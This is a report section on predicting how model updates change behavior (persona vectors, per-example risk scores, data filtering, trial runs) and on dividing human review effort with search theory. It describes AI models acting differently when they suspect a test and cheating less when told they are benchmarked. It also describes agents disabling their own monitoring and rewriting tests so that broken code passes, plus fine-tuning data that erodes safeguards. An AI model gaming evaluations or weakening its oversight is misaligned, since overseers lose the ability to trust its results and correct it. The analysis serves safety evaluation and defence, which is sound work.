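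For high-risk systems, the AI Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The test for high-risk systems is therefore based largely on a change's consequences, while the test in the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models is based largely on compute.

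The difference is partly because a stroke detector has a defined job, unlike a general-purpose model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate, before release, how far a given amount of fine-tuning could shift a model's behavior. An FDA-style plan partly avoids this problem because the maker only has to agree on the tests and limits beforehand, not predict the result of retraining. An AI lab could do the same for routine updates, but the plan would be only as good as its tests. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the GPT-4o update would probably have passed under a plan based on its existing tests.

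## Predicting how a model change will alter behavior

An FDA-style plan lists the tests a retrained model must pass, but a lab can run them only after retraining. If the lab could estimate a change's effect earlier, it could decide in advance how closely to review the change. Some methods estimate the effect mainly from the training data. Others use a trial version of the changed model, which takes more resources but lets the lab measure part of the effect directly.

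### Asking an AI model to read the data

The easiest approach is to show a dataset to an AI model and ask what training on it will do. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad conduct. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one kind of conduct, such as deception or sycophancy. The researchers ran the fine-tuning to determine the correct answers.

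Every dataset had 1,000 examples, so dataset size could not help predict the answer. Leading AI models did little better than chance when asked directly, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behavior had an AUC of 0.45.

A more structured method worked better. It combined four numbers in a simple formula:

- how often that kind of conduct had emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
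- how coherently the dataset pushed toward it, according to an AI auditor that searched the data
- the dataset's strongest push toward any of the 16 kinds of conduct
- how often the target model already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning

This method reached an AUC of 0.80 on datasets and stronger models that were not used to develop it. The formula relied almost entirely on the dataset's strongest push toward any bad behavior, which fits the evidence on emergent misalignment. The target model's existing tendency had almost no predictive value on its own.

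An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many errors. The bad conduct increased in about 22% of the test cases, and the method's accuracy was about 70% when the researchers balanced the two outcomes. If it is right 70% of the time for each outcome, then in 1,000 cases it would catch 154 of the 220 increases, miss 66, and raise 234 false alarms. That accuracy is good enough to choose which datasets to test first, but not to approve a dataset without testing. The researchers also measured conduct with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

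### Persona vectors

An AI auditor reads a dataset's text, whereas persona vectors use the target model's internal response to that text. Anthropic introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), testing it mainly on three traits: malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. It has four steps:

1. Researchers write instructions that bring out a trait and opposite instructions that suppress it.
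2. The model answers the same questions under both sets of instructions. Researchers record its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and subtract one set's average from the other's. The difference is the persona vector, a direction associated with the trait.
3. They run the training answers through the unchanged model and measure how far the activations lie along that direction. They do the same with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. The difference shows how far the dataset leans toward the trait.
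4. They fine-tune the model, have an AI judge score the trait in its new answers, and compare the result with the lean.

In symbols, the lean is

lean = average of [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)] · v

where a is the average activation for an answer and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. A dataset made of the model's own answers has a lean of about zero. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that such answers damage safety much less than answers from elsewhere.

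Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The shift in a model's activations along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly its answers showed that trait. A lab can measure this shift only after training, but it can measure beforehand how far a dataset leans toward a trait, and this also predicted which traits would grow.

The vectors were worse at identifying which trait was growing. Shifts along one trait's vector also correlated with other traits, with coefficients of 0.34 to 0.86. A large lean may therefore be better at predicting that a dataset will cause trouble than at predicting what kind.

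The researchers also tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations with chatbots. Models fine-tuned on the conversations that leaned most toward a trait showed more of it than models fine-tuned on a random selection. This remained true after an AI filter removed conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples would probably get past a human reviewer too. Romantic role-play, for instance, leaned toward sycophancy, and answers to vague questions leaned toward making things up.

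Building a vector takes little text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a later study of the open model OLMo 3, used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, or 100 answers for each trait. The more demanding step is generating the model's own answer to every training prompt, which takes a lot of computation for a big dataset. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its maker's service can't use it.

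*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure can fail to extract a direction for some traits, although using the vector from a related fine-tuned model can recover it. It leaves open whether a model's map of traits carries over to other models or survives fine-tuning. Until researchers know, a lab should probably rebuild its vectors for each new model.

Someone also has to think of a trait before building a vector for it. A sycophancy vector might have helped OpenAI foresee the sycophancy in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but a company that wasn't testing for sycophancy might not have built one. Vectors take few enough resources to build that a lab could keep a long list of them, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

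### Scoring single training examples

A dataset's average tendency can hide a few damaging examples. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first studied how a model's weights change when it trains on harmless data, then developed SQSD, a method that gives each example its own risk score.

For each model, researchers trained one copy to be safer and another on 3,000 harmful examples. They subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's weights to get a "safety" direction and a "danger" direction. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, its weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction.

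The safety rating of the model's answers fell only from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. This is a problem for any rule that sets review effort by the size of a change, including one based on how far the weights move. Two updates of equal size can have very different effects if the first leaves the model close to the point where safety collapses and the second pushes it past that point.

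To score an example, the researchers calculate how one training step on it would move each part of the network, then compare that movement with the two directions:

risk = Σ [cos(step, danger) − cos(step, safety)]

The sum runs over the parts of the network. The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B with two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They ranked the examples by risk, formed five groups of 1,000, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. They measured how often each model gave harmful answers to a set of harmful questions. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, using one version of the danger direction, the rates from the riskiest group to the safest were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. A reviewer could not have predicted these differences by counting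 examples, because the groups were all the same size.

The table compares SQSD with other methods. The gap is the difference in harmful answers between the riskiest and safest groups, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. The last column gives the number of combinations in which harm fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest.

| Method | Basis of the score | Average gap (percentage points) | Correct order |
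|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, danger direction from the BeaverTails dataset | Movement of the weights | 55.3 | 5 of 6 |
| SQSD, danger direction from the Aegis dataset | Movement of the weights | 44.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model trained to judge safety | Text of the example | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | Activations compared with safe and unsafe examples | 33.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Bi-Anchor (representations) | Activations compared with 10 harmful examples | 0.6 | 0 of 6 |

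A random ranking would put five groups in the correct order about once in 120 tries, so SQSD clearly measures something real. Its advantage in finding the extremes is less certain, because with the Aegis direction the average gap was hardly larger than with the reward model, which uses only the text and is much simpler to run.

LARF (Layer-Aware Representation Filtering) is the method in the table most similar to persona vectors. It finds the layer that most affects refusals, averages that layer's activations separately for known safe and unsafe examples, and scores each new example by which average it resembles more. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, its gap was 83 points, larger than any gap SQSD achieved. On Llama-2 it had no useful signal, so a lab would have to check LARF on its own model before relying on it.

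SQSD's results are probably somewhat better than they would be in practice. The scores depend on which saved copy of the model the researchers start from, and in at least three of the 12 SQSD tests they chose a different copy after their first choice predicted harm poorly. The order was correct in seven of the other nine tests, which is still far better than chance.

The method also requires training the two reference copies and running a pilot fine-tune to find a suitable starting point. Scoring then takes one gradient calculation per example, which determines how training would adjust the weights. Scoring the whole dataset takes about as much compute as one training pass over it, compared with the ten passes in the researchers' fine-tuning runs.

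### What size adds to the prediction

Wang and colleagues ranked individual examples in Dolly by size, measured as answer length, and found no consistent relationship between size and harmfulness. The group with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, led to harmful answers only 1.8% of the time.

The number of examples did matter when the kind of data stayed the same. Increasing the Alpaca data from 3,000 to 50,000 examples lowered Qwen3-8B's safety rating by 4.1 points, from 3.8 to −0.3. Choosing the riskiest group of 1,000 Alpaca examples instead of the safest made a difference of 5.5 points on the same scale. The two experiments used different training settings, so the comparison is rough, but content appears to matter at least as much as a large increase in size.

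*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* gives a more extreme example. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which produced misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then traced those answers to the training examples that contributed most, and retrained the model on selected parts of the data. With about 295 examples, or 5% of the data, the rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they selected. An example's length was again a poor predictor of its influence.

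A lab can know that a training example is bad without knowing how much damage it will do. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a harmfulness classifier separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). Influence scores separated them less well (0.92) but were at least as useful for choosing which examples to remove. However, a lab can calculate those scores only after it has trained a misaligned model, so they are better for diagnosing a failed trial than for preventing one.

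In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) apply the same idea to single tokens. They measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each token in the training answers, then repeated the training while ignoring the tokens with the largest increases. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. Ignoring the same number of random tokens made no difference. In Llama, the harmful signal seemed to lie more in the confident wording of the bad medical advice than in its medical vocabulary, so a reviewer checking only the facts might overlook it.

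### Filtering a dataset

A good prediction could let a lab repair a dataset instead of rejecting it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 conversations that had passed content moderation, drawn from the public training dataset UltraChat. An AI classifier used the forecasting method's warnings to remove examples, and they fine-tuned four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice test, this filter produced the lowest or joint-lowest increase in bad conduct for all four models.

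For three of the models, removing half of the examples at random was worse than all three other options, including leaving the dataset unfiltered. A smaller dataset is therefore not necessarily safer.

The benefit was less clear in longer conversations. GPT-4.1's misalignment rose by 0.09 with the forecast-based filter and by 0.13 without filtering, but the margins of error overlapped. The filter also had mixed results compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples. A lab that filters its data this way still has to test the finished model.

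Adding training examples can change a model's behavior, as removing them can. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 Alpaca examples and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 without safety examples, 1.84 with 100 chosen at random, and 1.39 with 100 refusals chosen to cover different kinds of harm, a 41% reduction from the first score. The abstract gives the added data as 0.05%, but 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000. Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

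### Training a trial version

The most direct way to predict a change's effect is to test it on a small scale. A lab trains two versions of a model that differ only in the proposed change, gives both the same prompts, and has judges compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. An edit to a system prompt or a setting requires no training, so the lab can compare the old and new products immediately, as Anthropic did when it removed single lines from Claude Code's prompt.

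A training change needs several trial runs because the random seed alone can noticeably shift the result, as Cao and colleagues found. A trial on a small model may also misjudge the size of the effect on a larger one. Wang and colleagues used risk scores from Qwen3-8B to choose training data for two larger models in the same family. The scores ranked the five groups of data correctly each time, but the harm was smaller in larger models. After training on the riskiest group, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 71% of the time, the 14-billion one 55% and the 32-billion one 29%.

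A trial on a small model could also have missed the problem in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, because the two open models most clearly affected by insecure code were among the largest.

Rankings of single examples may transfer less well between models than rankings of large groups. In the bad-advice experiments, influence scores for car advice mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 between different models, and some correlations for career and education advice were negative. Scores from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. All of those examples were harmful, and ranking harmful examples against one another is probably harder than separating risky examples from safe ones.

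### How many prompts a comparison needs

Rare conduct requires a surprisingly large test. Suppose a change introduces a fault that appears in one of every 1,000 replies. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a changed model gives a bad reply once in 1,000, a lab that samples 500 replies has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. The lab needs about 3,000 replies to raise that chance to 95%, and it should expect only about three bad replies among them. If an automated judge wrongly flags one good reply in 200, it will also raise about 15 false alarms in the larger sample, so a person will have to read the flagged replies.

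If the old model already has the fault, the lab needs many more replies. It would need about 23,500 from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

The test also needs varied prompts. Suppose the fault appears every time for one prompt in 1,000 and never for the others. Running 100 prompts 30 times each produces 3,000 replies but has only about a 10% chance of including a prompt that triggers the fault. None of these numbers depends on the size of the change.

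### Comparing the models' internals

Internal measurements can reveal a change in a model before its effects are common enough to appear in answers. A lab compares the weights of the old and new models, or runs the same text through both and compares their activations. Every prompt run this way gives a measurement, whereas most prompts in a test for rare behavior don't elicit it. For example, OpenAI's toxic-persona feature became more active well before the standard test of behavior detected emergent misalignment.

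A lab can also use persona vectors and SQSD's danger direction to measure how far the finished model has moved along each direction, instead of predicting the movement from the data. To collect the activations, the lab runs the model on a fixed set of text, which takes much less compute than generating and judging tens of thousands of replies.

A given shift is harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B's weights moved a long way along the danger direction before its answers became much less safe, so a lab that rejected every update that caused a shift would block many harmless ones. Detecting a shift is therefore a good reason to run more tests of behavior, but finding none is weak evidence of safety because the lab may have checked the wrong directions.

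### When a model suspects a test

Pre-release tests predict a model's behavior after release only if it behaves the same way in both settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

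凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, reports that in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily act on it, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how much the suspicion distorts the results.

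Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it suspects a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could probably also suspect a test without writing it down.

Anthropic has looked in its models' internals for suspicion that they are being tested. It found that treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the company doesn't report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

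Comparing two versions on the same prompts doesn't remove the problem if one version is more sensitive to being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which two Claude models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. The table shows how often each model cheated, with and without an added line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

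| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Apparent improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but the 11-word line doubled the apparent improvement.

Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests at OpenAI with similar decisions in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was measuring.

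Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose of the evaluation improved their results, and telling them a wrong one worsened them. This may explain why the added line affected Fable 5.2 so strongly, since the line also revealed that the benchmark measured behavior. A lab can check for this by running part of its test suite on both versions, with and without such a line. If the difference between the versions changes, the lab should give more weight to prompts that closely resemble real use, and to a gradual release that lets it compare the predicted behavior with what users get.

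## A worked example of dividing review effort by predicted effect

A team that can roughly predict how changes will alter a system's behavior still has to decide how many hours to spend reviewing each one. Search planners have a similar problem when they divide limited time among the areas where a missing ship might be. The mathematics they use began with a US Navy group that looked for efficient ways to find enemy submarines during the Second World War. In *The Theory of Search*, Koopman (1957) later published the part on how to distribute search effort.

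### The rule

Suppose a team has a fixed number of hours to divide among several changes. For each change, p is the chance that it has a harmful effect, L is what that effect would cost if it reached users, and t measures how slowly review finds it. The team chooses the hours h for each change that minimize

Σ p × L × exp(−h/t)

The product pL is the expected loss with no review, and exp(−h/t) is the chance that h hours of review miss the fault. If t is 5, five hours of review miss 37% of faults and ten hours miss 14%, so each hour finds less than the one before. (In the earlier formula for behavioral effect, p(x) meant how often a situation occurs. Here p is the chance of harm.)

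More time on a change reduces the expected loss at a rate of

(pL/t) × exp(−h/t)

The best plan gives the next minute to the change with the highest rate. Once two changes have the same highest rate, they share the time. A change whose rate stays below the highest gets none.

The exponential curve is only an illustration. *On the testing resource allocation problem* (Pietrantuono, 2020), a survey of 68 studies, uses the same curve in a worked example about software testing. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes it as fairly realistic for many military searches but as having definite drawbacks elsewhere. The curve may fit code review poorly, because a reviewer who lacks the context to recognize a fault may never find it, however long they look.

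### Twenty hours for three changes

Suppose the team has 20 hours to review three changes: a 2,000-line refactoring, a one-line edit to a system prompt, and 50 new training examples. It estimates their expected losses, pL, at 1, 50 and 60 respectively. These numbers are invented, and the unit could be thousands of dollars. An expected loss of 50 could then mean a 5% chance of losing $1 million or a 50% chance of losing $100,000.

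The table compares two ways of dividing the time. The first goes by line count and treats each training example as one line.

| Change | pL | t | Hours by line count | Loss left | Hours by the rule | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-line refactoring | 1 | 10 | 19.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One-line prompt edit | 50 | 5 | 0.01 | 49.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 50 training examples | 60 | 5 | 0.5 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
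| Total | 111 | | 20 | 104.5 | 20 | 15.8 |

Allocating the 20 hours by line count prevents about 6% of the expected loss, while allocating them by the rule prevents about 86%. The rule starts with the training data, where review initially reduces expected loss by 12 per hour, compared with 10 for the prompt edit and 0.1 for the refactoring. After about 55 minutes, the rate for the training data falls to 10, and the rule splits the remaining time equally between the training data and the prompt edit. The refactoring would get review time only if the team had more than about 47 hours.

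Most of the nine and a half hours for the one-line change would go into writing test prompts, comparing answers from the old and new versions, and investigating the differences. The refactoring would still go through automated tests, but no person would review it. This is risky if the engineers are wrong about what it does. If its true pL is 30, the expected loss rises from 15.8 to 44.8.

The result for line count also depends on an arbitrary conversion. If the team counted each training example as 40 lines, the examples would get half the time and the expected loss would fall to 58.4. The prompt edit would still get almost no time.

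### When size works well

The example puts nearly all the risk in the two smallest changes, so a size rule was bound to do badly. Suppose instead the team has three ordinary code changes of 600, 300 and 100 lines, with pL of 60, 30 and 10 and the same t of 5. Dividing the 20 hours in proportion to size gives them 12, 6 and 2 hours and leaves an expected loss of 21.2. The best possible split is 10.8, 7.3 and 1.9 hours, which leaves an expected loss of 20.7.

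The size rule may even do better here, because estimating risk takes time. If the team spent one of its 20 hours on estimates, the best division of the other 19 would leave a loss of 22.2. In the first example, an hour of estimating would raise the loss only from 15.8 to 17.4, still far below the 104.5 under the size rule.

If t is also proportional to size, dividing the hours in proportion to size is exactly optimal, because every line then carries the same risk and takes the same time to check.

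Dividing effort by size also does fairly well in Pietrantuono's example, which splits 100 person-days of testing among five components of a real security system, using hypothetical fault figures. The best division is expected to find 366 of 592 faults, compared with 351 for division by size and 343 for an equal split. However, the largest component has less than three times as many lines as the smallest, while the changes a lab reviews can range from one line to thousands.

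### A procedure for everyday use

A team doesn't need to solve an equation for every change. It can get much of the benefit from five steps:

1. **Classify the change by what it can affect.** Davila and Nunes describe a tool that follows dependencies from edited code to the finished products that rely on it. It gives priority to changes that affect critical products or many products. This works for a refactoring, but there is no comparable map for a prompt or a set of weights, so changes to those should start with a high estimate.
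2. **Estimate the effect cheaply.** A scale of 1, 10 and 100 for pL is probably enough. A risk score can supply the estimate for code, a forecast from the examples can supply it for training data, and a quick comparison of answers can supply it for a prompt.
3. **Assign the check that would find the likely fault fastest.** An expert may spot a faulty permission check in minutes, while a change in a chatbot's tone may need a large set of test conversations. Eberhart, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Architecture-Guided Test Resource Allocation Via Logic*, give each component its own curve relating testing effort to confidence. They recommend repeating the calculation as components pass tests, which moves effort to where confidence is still low.
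4. **Release the change gradually.** Starting with 1% of users lowers L, provided the team can notice a fault and undo the change. OpenAI says that no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior, so it pairs testing before release with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.
5. **Audit a random sample of low-scored changes.** A few of the changes that would otherwise get little or no human review get a full one.

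The audits are necessary to catch mistakes in the scores. If reviewers look closely only at changes with high scores, they find faults mostly there, and the records seem to confirm the scores even when they are wrong. Incident counts only partly solve this problem because, as *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* acknowledges, engineers may fix some faults without ever recording an incident.

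Auditors shouldn't know that a change had a low score, and the sample has to be large enough to support a conclusion. If 50 audits find no harmful change, the true rate of harmful changes could still plausibly be as high as 6%. After 300 audits with none found, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Both limits assume that the auditors would recognize a harmful change, so some audits should include behavioral tests as well as reading.

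A higher estimate of faults doesn't always justify more review. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) gives an example with two modules and limited time, where the second module has 15 defects. It is best to test the first module if it has 24 defects, but the second if the first has 25. In this model, a module works only if none of its remaining defects causes a failure, so removing one of many barely improves its reliability. A reviewer who finds several serious faults early should probably send the change back to its author instead of spending more hours on it.

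### Why prompts and training data often need tests

*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best speed for formal inspection at about one 300-word page an hour. At that speed, the 22-word instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt to limit length would take a little over four minutes to inspect. Reading it for another hour would probably have helped little, because the damage depended on how the model responded to the words.

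Some risks are not in the diff. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of code that passes users' text to a language model. The code may look harmless, but a user can later send text containing instructions that the model follows.

Suppose a set of behavioral tests takes two hours of staff time and catches 80% of harmful effects from the prompt edit in the first example. The tests lower the edit's pL by 40, from 50 to 10. According to the formula, two hours of ordinary review would lower the expected loss by about 16. If the team then uses the rule to divide the remaining 18 hours, the total expected loss falls from 15.8 to 9.1. The true benefit would probably be smaller, since faults the tests miss may also be harder for people to find.

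People still need to choose the tests and judge the results, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. Reviewers can also remove openly harmful training examples before anyone pays for a training run. They are less reliable with examples that look innocent, such as the ten that Qi and colleagues used to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

### Changes that always need full review

Any change to monitoring or permissions should get full review, even if it is one line long and has a low predicted risk. A fault there makes other faults more damaging. Suppose monitoring normally catches problems early enough to prevent four-fifths of the damage. If a change silently disables it, L becomes five times as high for everything the team ships afterward, and the expected loss of 15.8 in the first example becomes about 79. The team would also stop collecting some of the evidence it uses for its risk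 scores.

An AI agent may make such a change without intending to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Full review here means someone responsible for the safeguard reads the whole change and runs a test that should trigger the safeguard. For a monitor, the test could be a planted bad action that should raise an alarm. Anthropic advises software teams to require approval from a human owner of the affected code, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the required total. It also advises them to cancel approvals when someone adds edits, turn off the option to bypass review, and keep the owners' login credentials away from agents.

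Tests need similar protection. Osmani warns that an agent may break a feature and then rewrite the test so that the broken behavior passes. Meta's RADAR excludes AI routines with words such as "test" in their names, to keep them from changing test infrastructure without human oversight.

Many edits to these areas are harmless, so this policy wastes some effort. The waste is limited if few changes qualify. If a team merges 500 changes a week and ten of them qualify, spending two extra hours on each adds 20 hours of review a week.

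### When the estimates are wrong

The most serious objection to the rule is that nobody knows the true p and L of a prompt edit. But the team can divide a fixed number of hours without exact values, because the division depends only on the ratios of pL between changes. If the team overestimates every pL tenfold, the division stays the same.

Errors in the ratios do increase the expected loss. Suppose the team underrates the prompt edit tenfold, at 5 instead of 50. The rule then gives the edit 3.8 hours and the training data 16.2, and the true expected loss rises from 15.8 to 26.8, still far below the 104.5 from dividing the hours by line count. Dividing them equally among the three changes gives a loss of 29.5, so the rule does worse than an equal split only if the team underrates the prompt edit by more than about 13-fold. If the team rated the edit as harmless, the loss would be 52.1.

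Search theory has the same difficulty. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) proves that the best plan according to a searcher's beliefs can do worse than another plan when judged by where the target actually is. As search time increases, however, the chance of finding the target approaches 1 even if the beliefs were poor. Good estimates therefore matter most when reviewers are short of time, which is also when a team is most likely to use a rule like this.

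Rough guesses have sometimes worked well. Samuelson's *Search Theory* describes the 1968 search for the lost US submarine Scorpion. Analysts turned experts' scenarios for the loss into a probability map, and searchers found the wreck within 200 yards of the most likely cell. Koopman objected to such subjective probabilities, but Lawrence Stone, who worked on the search, says it is hard to apply the theory without them. One success doesn't show that guesses are usually this good, but a team that divides its review hours by the size of each change is also guessing about risk.

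A team can rely less on any one guess by trying several. If the prompt edit gets at least four hours under every plausible estimate, those hours are easy to justify. Pietrantuono, Potena and colleagues use a more formal version of this idea in *Multiobjective Testing Resource Allocation under Uncertainty* to look for ways to divide testing effort that remain valid when the inputs are somewhat wrong.

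### Split changes and small changes that add up

As with Meta's risk score, splitting a change can lower the score of each part. If changes with a pL above 20 need an expert, an author can split a change with a pL of 50 into five parts that each score 10. A line-count limit has the same weakness and is easier to exploit, since the author can see exactly where the limit is.

Splitting a change is often useful. Osmani recommends small pull requests because people can read them. To keep this benefit, the team could give pull requests one score as a group if they serve the same task or edit the same prompt within, say, two weeks, and then test the combined result.

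Random audits also help, provided an auditor who checks one part of a split change then looks at the whole group. If the team audits 5% of low-scored changes, a change split into ten parts has a 40% chance of having at least one part audited.

Small changes can add up without anyone trying to avoid review. Suppose a model correctly refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each of ten updates lowers this by one percentage point. In a test with 1,000 requests, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about one point, so each decline is hard to distinguish from chance. After ten updates, the model refuses 85%. Comparing the final version with the original would show a drop more than seven times its standard error.

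When a team compares updates with a fixed older version, it could set a limit on the total change, such as three points. Once the total passes that limit, the next update gets full review whatever its own score. The older version has to be a good one, and the team should replace it only after deciding that it wants the new behavior.

### The cost of testing and the appeal of a simple rule

Teams can reduce the work of testing every prompt edit and training change by testing some of them together. Suppose ten prompt edits each have an independent 2% chance of failing. If the team tests them as a batch and retests each edit separately only when the batch fails, it needs an average of 2.8 rounds of tests instead of ten. But an improvement from one edit can hide damage from another, so the team should still test high-risk edits separately.

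Selective review can also cause delays. In *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014), inspecting only selected pieces of code reduced total effort but made the simulated project take somewhat longer.

Without a deliberate policy, busy reviewers may skip changes anyway. Osmani cites a March 2026 report by the analytics company Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams adopted AI. The number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells products to such teams, as Osmani notes, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

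Size is still a simple guide, most useful for estimating how long a change takes to read. *Multi-Granularity Detector for Vulnerability Fixes* (2023) notes that the usual measures of inspection effort count lines of code. A team could use size to estimate t and to divide time among ordinary code changes of the same kind.

A rule based on the kind of change can be almost as simple. For example, reviewers can apply Anthropic's rule for edits to Claude Code's prompt just by checking which file changed. Such rules can also be wrong. Lowering Claude Code's default effort setting affected most users, but it was a configuration change, which Osmani suggests needs only an automated style check and a glance. A better rule would have reviewers check how many people a setting affects before deciding that a glance is enough.
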